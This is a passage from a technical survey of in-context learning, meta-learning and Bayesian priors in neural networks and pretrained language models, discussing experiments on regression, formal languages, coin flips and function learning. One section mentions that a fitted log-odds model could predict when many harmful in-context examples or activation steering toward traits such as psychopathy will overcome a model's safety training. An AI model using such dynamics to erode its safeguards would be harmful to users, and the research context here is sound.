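Outer training is itself gradient descent, and Rabinowitz also tested the LSTMs at different stages of it. In nonlinear regression, the LSTMs could estimate low frequencies early on and high frequencies only much later. In the bandit problem, contexts interfered strongly with each other at first, and outer training gradually removed this interference. Both patterns resemble ordinary training on a single problem. In linear regression, the LSTMs could estimate weak modes before strong ones, the reverse of the order in ordinary training.

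Rabinowitz cautions against reading much into these resemblances, because ordinary training has to find one matrix, while outer training has to find a procedure for estimating any matrix. There is no reason for the two to progress in the same order. The reversal might have the same cause as the failure on large singular values, if LSTMs have difficulty producing large outputs, but the experiments do not test this.

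A network whose outer training stops early can therefore be biased toward low frequencies even when its training tasks do not justify it. But unfinished training does not always leave the bias of ordinary gradient descent, since in linear regression it would leave the opposite bias.

### Learning from a good starting point

Much of the other work that compares the two kinds of learner uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). A network meta-trained this way is not an in-context learner. It learns each new task by ordinary gradient steps that change its weights, and outer training chooses the weights from which those steps start. With one step of size $\alpha$, outer training looks for initial weights $\theta$ that minimize

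$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[L_{\text{test}}(\theta')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

where both losses come from the same task but use different examples.

A starting point can have the same effect as a prior. In the earlier case where the training slopes cluster around 3, the Bayes-optimal slope after the pair $(1, 0.5)$ is 1.00. Seven gradient steps from 0 end well below that, but the same seven steps from 3 give 1.02. The starting slope acts as the mean of the prior, and stopping early limits how far the estimate moves from it. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) developed this idea by interpreting MAML as a way to infer a prior over tasks.

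The resemblance depends on when gradient descent stops. After 50 steps, it gives a slope of 0.50 from either starting point, while the Bayesian estimate stays at 1.00 regardless of computation time.

### A simplicity prior from simple languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used MAML to give a network a preference for simple languages. A language here is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as one or more copies of AB. They built the rules from a few basic operations, including joining, choosing between and repeating strings, and made rules with fewer operations more likely. The idea comes from a Bayesian learner by Yang and Piantadosi that searches for a short program to explain the strings it has seen.

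In each of 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths drew a language, trained a copy of an LSTM on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original's weights so that a new copy would do better. Afterwards they trained the resulting network on each of the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used. They scored it by how well the 25 strings it assigned the highest probability matched the 25 most likely strings of the language.

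The meta-trained network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, while an LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most 5 minutes to learn a language, and the Bayesian learner took between a minute and 7 days. Transformers benefited less from meta-training, which McCoy and Griffiths attribute to the difficulty transformers have with some of the operations that define the languages.

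In a 2023 preprint with the same title, McCoy and Griffiths also report results on 8.5 million words that parents spoke to children. The meta-trained network's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 19.67, hardly better than the 19.75 of an ordinary LSTM. The difference was larger with a small network and one thirty-second of the text, where meta-training gave 51.2 and ordinary training 57.4. This pattern is expected of a prior, which matters less as data accumulate.

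Because the artificial languages often repeated a unit, McCoy and Griffiths expected the network to handle nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room" better, and in most of their tests it did. Some of the languages contained two copies of the same string, and the network accordingly showed a larger drop in perplexity when a sentence followed a copy of itself. These effects show that the content of the meta-training mattered, but not whether the network had learned to prefer short rules or to repeat and copy.

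### Counters instead of a prior

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training leaves useful circuits, such as a counter, in a network's initial weights, and that a few gradient steps then adapt these circuits to a new language. They tested this in two ways, using the same kind of LSTM.

One experiment used 5,000 generated languages with description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100. Some networks saw mostly simple languages during meta-training, and others saw mostly complex ones. If the networks acquired the prior of their training data, those trained on complex languages should have generalized worse. Both groups did much better than LSTMs with random initial weights, and there was no clear difference between the two groups.

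Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on one language at a time. They chose nine languages from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them.

| Level | Counting | Copying | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Any number of a's | Any string | A row of separate bracket pairs |
| Context-free | Some a's, then as many b's | A string, then its reverse | Correctly nested brackets |
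| Context-sensitive | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in turn | The same string twice | Two kinds of bracket, each balanced separately |

They changed which symbol stood for which letter in every round, so the network could not simply memorize the strings. Each round trained the network on strings of length 1 to 10 and tested it on lengths 11 to 20, which rewards methods that generalize to longer strings. They then trained each network on the other eight languages and measured how much probability it gave to valid next symbols and how reliably it ranked them above invalid ones.

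Meta-training on a single context-free or context-sensitive language helped at least as much as meta-training on the 5,000 languages. Meta-training on a regular language gave no consistent benefit, even for learning other regular languages. Goodale and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRUs, a similar kind of network that cannot learn to count the way LSTMs can. Meta-training did not help the GRUs.

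The comparison between simple and complex languages is weaker evidence against a learned prior than it might seem. A Bayesian learner penalizes a language that was rare in training by only a few bits, as the code-length bound showed, and the evidence from ten strings can easily outweigh that penalty. The researchers also acknowledge that, because complexity has no upper limit, their complex set represents a preference for medium rather than high complexity.

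The single-language result is much harder to reconcile with a copied prior. A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only one language, and versions of it with different symbols, could never learn any other language. The GRU result supports the counter explanation, but Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the LSTMs to check that counters had formed.

### Overfitting and long strings

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, also dispute that the network acquired a prior. Part of their objection is about terminology. They reserve "prior" for something that enters the learner's objective along with the fit to the data, and MAML changes only the initial weights. By that standard, an in-context learner need not have a prior either. In the behavioural sense, whether a network has a prior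 depends on whether it acts like a Bayesian learner.

Well and colleagues found that it does so only if its training on the new language is short. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the strings. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with many possible strings. In the slope example, too, the influence of the starting point fades as the steps continue.

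Well and colleagues also questioned the scoring, because the 25 most likely strings of a language are usually short and many of them appear in the training data. So they tested whether the network could predict when a string should end, using strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's for every $n$ up to 1,000. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule and would be right for any $n$.

| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | Score on the 25 likeliest strings | Largest $n$ with the end predicted correctly |
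|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

With 1,000 or more strings, the network scored perfectly but had not learned the rule. On longer strings, it predicted the end too early, and the error grew with $n$. LSTMs can represent the exact rule, so the failure comes from training.

The table also gives some support to Goodale and colleagues. A network could hardly learn to count to 51 from ten strings with $n$ no larger than 4, so at least part of that ability must have been in the initial weights. Meta-training seems to have left an imprecise counter there. More training strings did not reliably make the counter more precise, although for the language with a's, b's and c's the largest correct $n$ rose from 21 with 10 strings to 82 with 100,000.

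### What would separate the explanations

The two explanations overlap, because a network that can easily arrive at a counting rule will favour languages that require counting, and this preference is a prior in the behavioural sense. They differ on whether the preference depends on how often each language occurred in meta-training or on which circuits those languages required.

To tell these apart, one could meta-train two networks on the same set of languages, all needing the same circuits, but make the simple languages common for one network and rare for the other. Both networks would then get a few ambiguous strings. For example, a, aa and aaa could come from the rule "any number of a's" or from a list of just those three strings. If frequency matters, the networks should give different probabilities to aaaa. Goodale and colleagues used this example to motivate their experiment, but they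 measured accuracy on a known target language rather than the choice between two rules.

Another test would be to locate the counter inside a meta-trained LSTM and disable it. If counters explain the benefit, the network should lose its advantage on counting languages. A general preference for short rules should still help it with simple languages that need no counting.

### Architecture and initial weights

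The failure of GRUs and the weaker results with transformers suggest that the architecture limits which biases meta-training can produce. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how large this effect is. They meta-trained 430 networks of four kinds with a variant of MAML that learns the step sizes as well as the initial weights. Each network then had a single gradient step to learn a new task. For comparison, they trained networks with random initial weights for up to 200 steps.

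One set of tasks came from *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024), which had applied the distillation method to logical rules. The network has to learn which of 16 objects, each with four yes-or-no features such as colour and size, satisfy a hidden rule. With five examples, the average accuracy of the randomly initialized networks ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or bits. After meta-training, the range was 82% to 86%. If all the networks were close to the best possible accuracy, the differences between them would have to shrink, but Bencomo and colleagues did not compute that limit.

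Architecture mattered more for handwritten characters. The network saw five examples of each of 20 characters and had to classify new examples of them, so random guessing would be 5% accurate.

| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all alphabets, 1 step | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
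| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-training brought the transformer's accuracy close to that of the convolutional network, whose architecture suits images. But the transformer lost much more accuracy than the convolutional network when meta-training included only ancient alphabets. A convolutional network with random initial weights did almost as well as a meta-trained fully connected one. Initial weights can thus make up for an unsuitable architecture, mainly when the new tasks resemble the meta-training tasks.

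In a set of modular arithmetic tasks, networks had to infer a function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy examples. Networks meta-trained on odd divisors up to 39 did fairly well on even ones up to 40, with mean squared errors between about 0.8 and 2.5. For networks meta-trained on divisors up to 20, errors on divisors from 21 to 40 were all above 50. With examples covering every input, a meta-trained LSTM reading binary numbers did worse than the same kind of network after one training step from random weights, with an error of 113 compared with 38. The learned bias hurt here because the meta-trained LSTMs kept fitting curves that looked like those for the smaller divisors, even though the examples clearly contradicted them.

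### How far these results apply to learning in context

Rabinowitz's results apply directly to in-context learners, because the LSTMs learned with fixed weights. The results with MAML apply only in part. Both meta-training methods minimize prediction error averaged over tasks, so the Bayes-optimal predictor is the best possible outcome for both, but a network meta-trained with MAML can use only predictors it can reach in a few gradient steps.

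Changing the weights also lets a network learn tasks absent from its meta-training. Goodale and colleagues' networks could learn eight languages after meta-training on one. An in-context learner trained on a single language, even with changing symbols, would only need to infer from the examples which symbol plays which part. Similarly, when Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 Markov chains, the transformers kept using order-3 statistics for simpler chains. The finding that one well-chosen language can replace 5,000 is therefore unlikely to hold for in-context learners.

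The idea that training leaves reusable circuits in the weights carries over more easily. One example is the counting circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in transformers. This mechanism is consistent with the prior, because counting transitions gives predictions that suit the whole population of Markov chains.

In-context learning has no direct equivalent of overfitting through too many gradient steps, although in-context learners have trouble with sequences longer than those in training. Language models can learn from the same examples either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which updates their weights.

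## What is known about pretrained language models

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers could compare a network with the best possible predictor for its tasks. Nobody can calculate that predictor for a language model trained on web text, because its task distribution is unknown, and later training on instructions or human feedback changes the model again. A model's answers can still show that it favours some hypotheses over others, as when GPT-4 tends to copy the first bit of a string, but it is much harder to tell whether its training data justify the preference.

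### Inference over latent concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a model trained only to continue documents should learn from examples at all. Their answer is that documents are coherent. A biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the text better if it infers early on what kind of document it is processing. They call this hidden property a latent concept, $\theta$. A prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" is not a biography, but the biography concept explains it well and makes "Polish" a likely continuation after Marie Curie. The model's prediction is

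$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta,$$

which is the posterior average from regression, with concepts in place of regression vectors.

The difficulty is that prompts are unlike documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that it can succeed anyway when each concept is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from word to word and determines which words are likely. They assume that the language model has fitted its training distribution exactly, and they make five further assumptions:

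- The separator between examples comes only from special hidden states, which always produce it.
- No concept makes the separator much more likely than the others do.
- Examples start in roughly the way that text after a separator starts in training.
- The concept behind the prompt occurs in training.
- The prior covers every concept, and the prompt's concept gives no transition between hidden states a probability of zero.

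The right concept wins if, for every rival $\theta$, an example of $k$ tokens (words or parts of words) satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side is the average evidence the example provides for the right concept $\theta^*$ over the rival. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins. Suppose each token provides 0.5 units of log-evidence and the joins subtract at most 3. A ten-token example then adds at least 2 on average, and three examples multiply the odds of the right concept by about $e^6 \approx 400$. Four-token examples would provide only 2 units each before the joins are counted, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

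The theorem describes the most probable answer as the number of examples goes to infinity, so we cannot use it to infer which concepts a real model favours when there are few examples.

Xie and colleagues tested the account on an artificial corpus of about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They used LSTMs and small transformers based on GPT-2. The table gives results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each.

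| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicted documents slightly worse than the two deeper transformers but did much better on prompts. Because prompts are very rare under the training distribution, the loss hardly constrains how a network handles them, and the architecture can therefore affect performance on them. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may benefit from their similarity to hidden Markov models.

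In-context learning failed when the corpus had only one concept, when its transitions were random, and when prompts came from concepts outside the corpus. A predictor that memorized its training concepts would also fail in the last case, and five concepts is far below the task-diversity threshold found in regression. These results support the account for networks trained on such a corpus, but they do not show that a large language model's tasks resemble a short list of hidden Markov models.

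### A test that works for any prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided the problem of the unknown prior by testing a property that holds for all priors. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 flips. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, on flip 11. Now let the learner invent flip 11 by sampling from its own prediction. The rule gives heads a probability of 9/13 on flip 12 if the invented flip is heads and 8/13 if it is tails. The average is

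$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

the same as before. Invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not move the prediction. A learner that went to 0.75 after an invented head and 0.60 after an invented tail would fail, because its average prediction would rise to 0.70.

This is the martingale property. For data $Z_{1:n}$ and any number of steps $k$ ahead, it requires

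$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

Every Bayesian learner that treats the data as independent draws from one unknown source satisfies the martingale property, which means that its predictions stay the same on average as it conditions on its own samples. Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of observations, let them generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages drifted further than those of a reference Bayesian model. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

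Most models passed when they were given 50 coin flips and generated 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing for coins with a 30% or 50% chance of heads. Violations became more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean −1. GPT-3.5 departed from the reference model in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that linked a symptom to a disease.

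A Bayesian learner should also become more certain as it sees more flips, so the estimates of the coin's bias implied by its generated continuations should vary less. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, this variation shrank more slowly than it would for a Bayesian learner. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. I think the results count only against Bayesian learners that treat the order of the data as irrelevant. Web text contains patterns, trends and endings, and a Bayesian learner with a prior over processes that produce them would not satisfy the martingale property. Even a network that carried out the inference of Xie and colleagues perfectly could violate the property, because order matters in a hidden Markov model.

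Small errors also accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going off course at each generated flip, 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations would contain such an error. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, so they kept the continuations short and removed outliers. The failures on Gaussian data and patient records, with 50 and 40 generated observations, are therefore stronger evidence than those on long runs of coin flips. Later coin experiments cover newer models but measure predictions on given flips, so we can't tell from them whether newer models would pass this test.

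### Biased priors and discounted evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They used Gemma-2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE, most of them with and without instruction tuning, and the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights.

One experiment used 50 different wordings of a prompt that announces a coin flip and leaves out the result. Every model tested favoured heads. When the prompt also stated the chance of heads, models without instruction tuning still generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever the stated chance. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated chance somewhat better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%. In the Pythia family, larger models were no more accurate than smaller ones.

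Including actual flips in the prompt worked better than stating the coin's bias. Three flips brought the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B much closer to the true bias, though a gap remained after 100. Part of such a gap is unavoidable, because even an exact Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would be off by about 4 percentage points on average after 100 flips of a fair coin.

To study the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues changed the coin halfway through, from 75% heads in the first 50 flips to 25% in the last 50. They compared the model's predictions with a learner that keeps running counts of heads and tails, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and shrinks both before adding each new flip:

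$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad p(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the estimate ends near 50%. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the old flips have almost no weight by the end, and the estimate is about 29%. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 fitted the models better, in some cases almost perfectly.

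"Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian" attributes most departures from the Bayesian answer to poor priors rather than faulty updates. But the models' updates are fitted with a factor that discounts older flips, and such discounting could come from either source. It wastes evidence if the coin never changes, but it is what a Bayesian learner should do if its prior includes changing coins.

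A learner that discounts also passes the martingale test. If it samples a flip from its own prediction, the average of its next prediction is still $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, for any $\gamma$. So the results on short runs of flips don't rule discounting out, and discounting alone would not explain the failures. The uncertainty check is better suited to detecting discounting, because at $\gamma = 0.95$ the two counts never add up to more than about 20, so beyond some point more flips don't make the learner more certain. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 showed a milder version of this, although Falck and colleagues did not fit a discount to them.

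*BayesBench* (2026), a later set of tests, includes a coin experiment with one flip per conversation turn. Predictions for coins with 25%, 50% and 75% heads moved apart as flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models frequently went too far toward 0% or 100%. These extreme predictions don't necessarily mean that the larger models misjudged the coin. The prompt asks for a prediction of the next flip, and always naming the more common side gives the most correct predictions on average. A model trained to give its best answer might do this, and the probability of its answer would then be a poor measure of its estimate of the coin's bias.

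### Measuring a prior in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, estimate a prior by fitting it to behaviour. They gave a model up to 128 examples of a character answering yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement. The characters had traits that the model initially showed with low probability, such as psychopathy, narcissism or moral nihilism. The researchers then measured how often the model's answer to a new question matched the character's.

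They also used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its prompt or weights. To make a steering vector, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that fit a trait and subtracted the average over contrasting prompts. They then added a multiple $m$ of this vector to the activations in one layer. Their model of the log-odds of a matching answer is

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

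where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ stands for the prior log-odds, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The last term has the same form as the evidence term that Wurgaft and colleagues used for outer training, with examples in place of training steps.

The formula predicts a sudden change in behaviour where the log-odds cross zero, at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

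For example, let $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the change comes at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds brings it forward to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 delays it to 64. Bigelow and colleagues point out that this could help predict when a long prompt full of harmful examples will overcome a model's safety training.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at steering strengths left out of the fit, and at 0.97 with the observed crossover points. The researchers also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but left larger models to future work. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. Where steering does work, it works in only one or a few layers and over a limited range of strengths.

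This is good evidence that examples and steering have additive effects on the log-odds, but weaker evidence that steering changes a prior. Anything that shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, including a simple output bias toward certain answers, would fit the formula equally well. The researchers mixed questions whose matching answer is yes with questions whose matching answer is no, but this rules out only the crudest such bias. The evidence term also does not grow in proportion to $N$, as it would for an exact Bayesian learner with independent examples.

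The prior $b$ is a fitted constant, and Bigelow and colleagues did not observe the prior probabilities of the concepts directly. The value of $b$ could reflect how rarely such characters occur in web text, or later training that suppressed them. A model's behaviour after both stages of training is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Rough or smooth functions

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* is closer to the regression experiments. It tests which curve a language model predicts when several fit the points. The researchers drew functions from Gaussian processes with two different kernels. A kernel specifies how closely a function's values at two inputs depend on each other. One kernel gave rough functions with no well-defined slope at any point, and the other gave very smooth ones. Each prompt listed up to 49 noisy points as text, and the model had to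 predict the value at a new input. The main experiments used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, and others used Llama-3, Gemma-3 and Mistral models.

With enough points, the Qwen-3 models' errors generally approached those of exact Gaussian-process regression and were well below those of a rule that copies the value at the nearest input. Llama-3.1-70B beat that rule only occasionally and the Mistral models did very poorly, so the Qwen-3 result does not hold for language models in general.

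To infer which functions the models prefer, the researchers calculated what distribution a Gaussian process would predict from the same points under each kernel. They then scored the language model's answer by its log-likelihood under each distribution. For functions of one variable, the kernel that produces the roughest functions scored best, and they concluded that the models favour rough functions.

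Their own check undermines this, because the method still scored the rough kernel higher when they ran it on answers from an exact Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. A rough kernel predicts a wider distribution, so large misses lower its score less. To correct for this, they added the same extra variance to all the distributions, choosing the value that best fitted all the answers. The corrected scores were higher for smoother kernels, depending partly on the data, but among smooth kernels they were still higher for those whose functions vary over short distances.

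The correction has its own bias, as a hypothetical example shows. If the model's answer differs from each kernel's prediction by exactly 0.15, it gives no reason to prefer either kernel.

| Kernel | Standard deviation of its prediction | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Smooth | 0.05 | −2.42 | 0.47 |

The rough kernel does better on the original score, and the smooth kernel does better on the corrected one. Neither score is a reliable guide to the model's preference here.

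For functions of three and four variables, the smoothest kernel scored best even without the correction, and the researchers infer that the models have a stronger bias towards regularity in higher dimensions. The width of the distributions may explain this result too. The functions had a variance of 0.001, but the Gaussian processes used for scoring assumed a variance of 1. In four dimensions the average score was about −0.88 for the roughest kernel and −0.75 for the smoothest. An answer at the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1 scores −0.92, so these scores are close to what an answer near zero would get if the points had barely changed the kernel's predictive distribution. Among distributions with nearly the same centre, the narrowest gives an answer near that centre the highest score. The scores in four dimensions also hardly depended on whether the functions were rough or smooth.

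The experiment therefore shows that some language models are good at regression on text, but not whether they prefer rough or smooth functions. A direct test would use prompts where the two kernels predict clearly different values, as they do in one-example regression (0.40 and 0.96).

### The same information in context and in weights

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, tested whether an in-context learner generalizes like gradient descent on the same architecture by giving a network the same examples either in its prompt or through training. Each example has two features. The first is A or B, and the second is X or W. The network learns that AX and AW have one label and BW has another, then has to label BX. The first feature alone explains all the examples, so a learner that looks for the shortest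 rule gives BX the same label as BW. A learner that compares whole items finds BX equally similar to AX and BW, so it chooses each label half the time.

Small transformers that learned these labels in their weights followed the rule every time. To test learning in context, Chan and colleagues first trained transformers on prompts in which the item to label always belonged to one of the classes shown. When these networks were given the new problem in a prompt, they compared whole items and split their answers evenly.

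This result bears on whether in-context learners inherit the biases of their training. Gradient descent favoured the simpler, one-feature rule when it was used to learn the examples directly, but the in-context learner it produced had no such preference. Either strategy would have solved the training prompts, so the loss cannot explain why the learner compared whole items. Some other property of the architecture or of outer training must have favoured comparison. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that very small transformers also memorized rather than generalized, however the researchers supplied information in context. It presents this as agreeing with Chan and colleagues, not as an independent confirmation.

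Pretrained language models behaved differently. Chan and colleagues described the items by colour and shape, used nonsense words as labels, and tested models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. Because the models might favour colour anyway, the researchers measured how much more often a model used a feature when that feature predicted the labels. The largest model partly followed the rule, the 7-billion model did so less, and the smallest hardly did at all. The models date from 2022. The researchers did not test how the models generalize from their weights, because that would have required control over the pretraining data.

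Fan (2026) argues in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers approximate the same Bayesian predictor. The argument assumes that the network can represent this predictor and that the fine-tuning data are samples from the predictor's output. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the observed labels instead. In the one-example regression problem, the Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior is 0.40, while training a slope until it fits the observed label gives 0.50. The two methods can therefore give different answers even when the network can represent the Bayesian predictor.

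*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares in-context learning with fine-tuning in large pretrained models. The researchers created new datasets so that the models could not already know the facts from pretraining. They supplied the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested several kinds of generalization. Fine-tuned models sometimes generalized surprisingly narrowly, and in-context learning generalized better in some cases.

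In-context learning and fine-tuning start from the same pretrained weights, so the pretraining corpus alone cannot explain why they generalize differently. The difference has to come from how each method uses the new information. A model can combine two facts while it processes them in a prompt. Fine-tuning trains it to reproduce each fact, which may never require connecting them. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers improved generalization on their datasets and on other benchmarks when they supplemented the fine-tuning data with inferences a model had drawn in context.

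This result seems to conflict with that of Chan and colleagues, whose small networks learned the general rule only in their weights, but the two studies test different abilities. Chan and colleagues tested which of two features a network uses, while the later study tested whether models already trained on language can combine facts. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two methods. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on formal languages, where researchers know the exact rule that a model should learn.

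### Tracing a prior to its training data

The preference for heads is a clear case of a model having a prior, but its origin is less certain. Gupta and colleagues note that some models split "tails" into two tokens, which happens to words less frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. This suggests that the preference comes from word frequencies. However, they did not count how often coins land heads in the training text or retrain a model on altered text.

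Chan and colleagues changed the training data, though only for small transformers. A network trained on prompts that only the one-feature rule could solve also followed the rule on new prompts. The same architecture produced either kind of in-context learner, depending on its training tasks. They suggest that natural language, which combines words by rules, has a similar effect on large models. The experiment shows that training data can create a preference for rules, but its training prompts had the same form as the test prompts, so it doesn't show that ordinary text creates one. Making the small networks larger did not make them follow rules more often, so size alone does not seem to explain the trend in the pretrained models, at least over the range tried.

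In the function-learning study, researchers added small weight matrices to the pretrained model Qwen-3-8B and trained them on smooth functions of one variable. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded answers close to the true value. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the model's answers under one smooth kernel, before training and after 2,000 steps.

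| Functions in the prompt | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Comparisons within a row use the same kernel and functions, so differences in width cannot distort them. A learner with a smooth prior should give smooth answers even when the points come from a rough function. The answers became smoother for both kinds of function after reinforcement learning, but only for the kind used in training after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have changed the model's prior more generally. Or it may only have made the answers less erratic, which raises the likelihood under any kernel. The researchers suspect this happened in Llama-3.1-8B, where both methods raised the scores for all kernels.

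These experiments show that training can change how a model generalizes from its prompt, but none traces a large model's existing preference back to its corpus. A fairly direct test for the coin would be to swap "heads" and "tails" wherever a training corpus mentions coin flips and train a second model from scratch on the edited text. If the preference came from the outcomes in the text, the second model should favour tails by about as much as the first favours heads.
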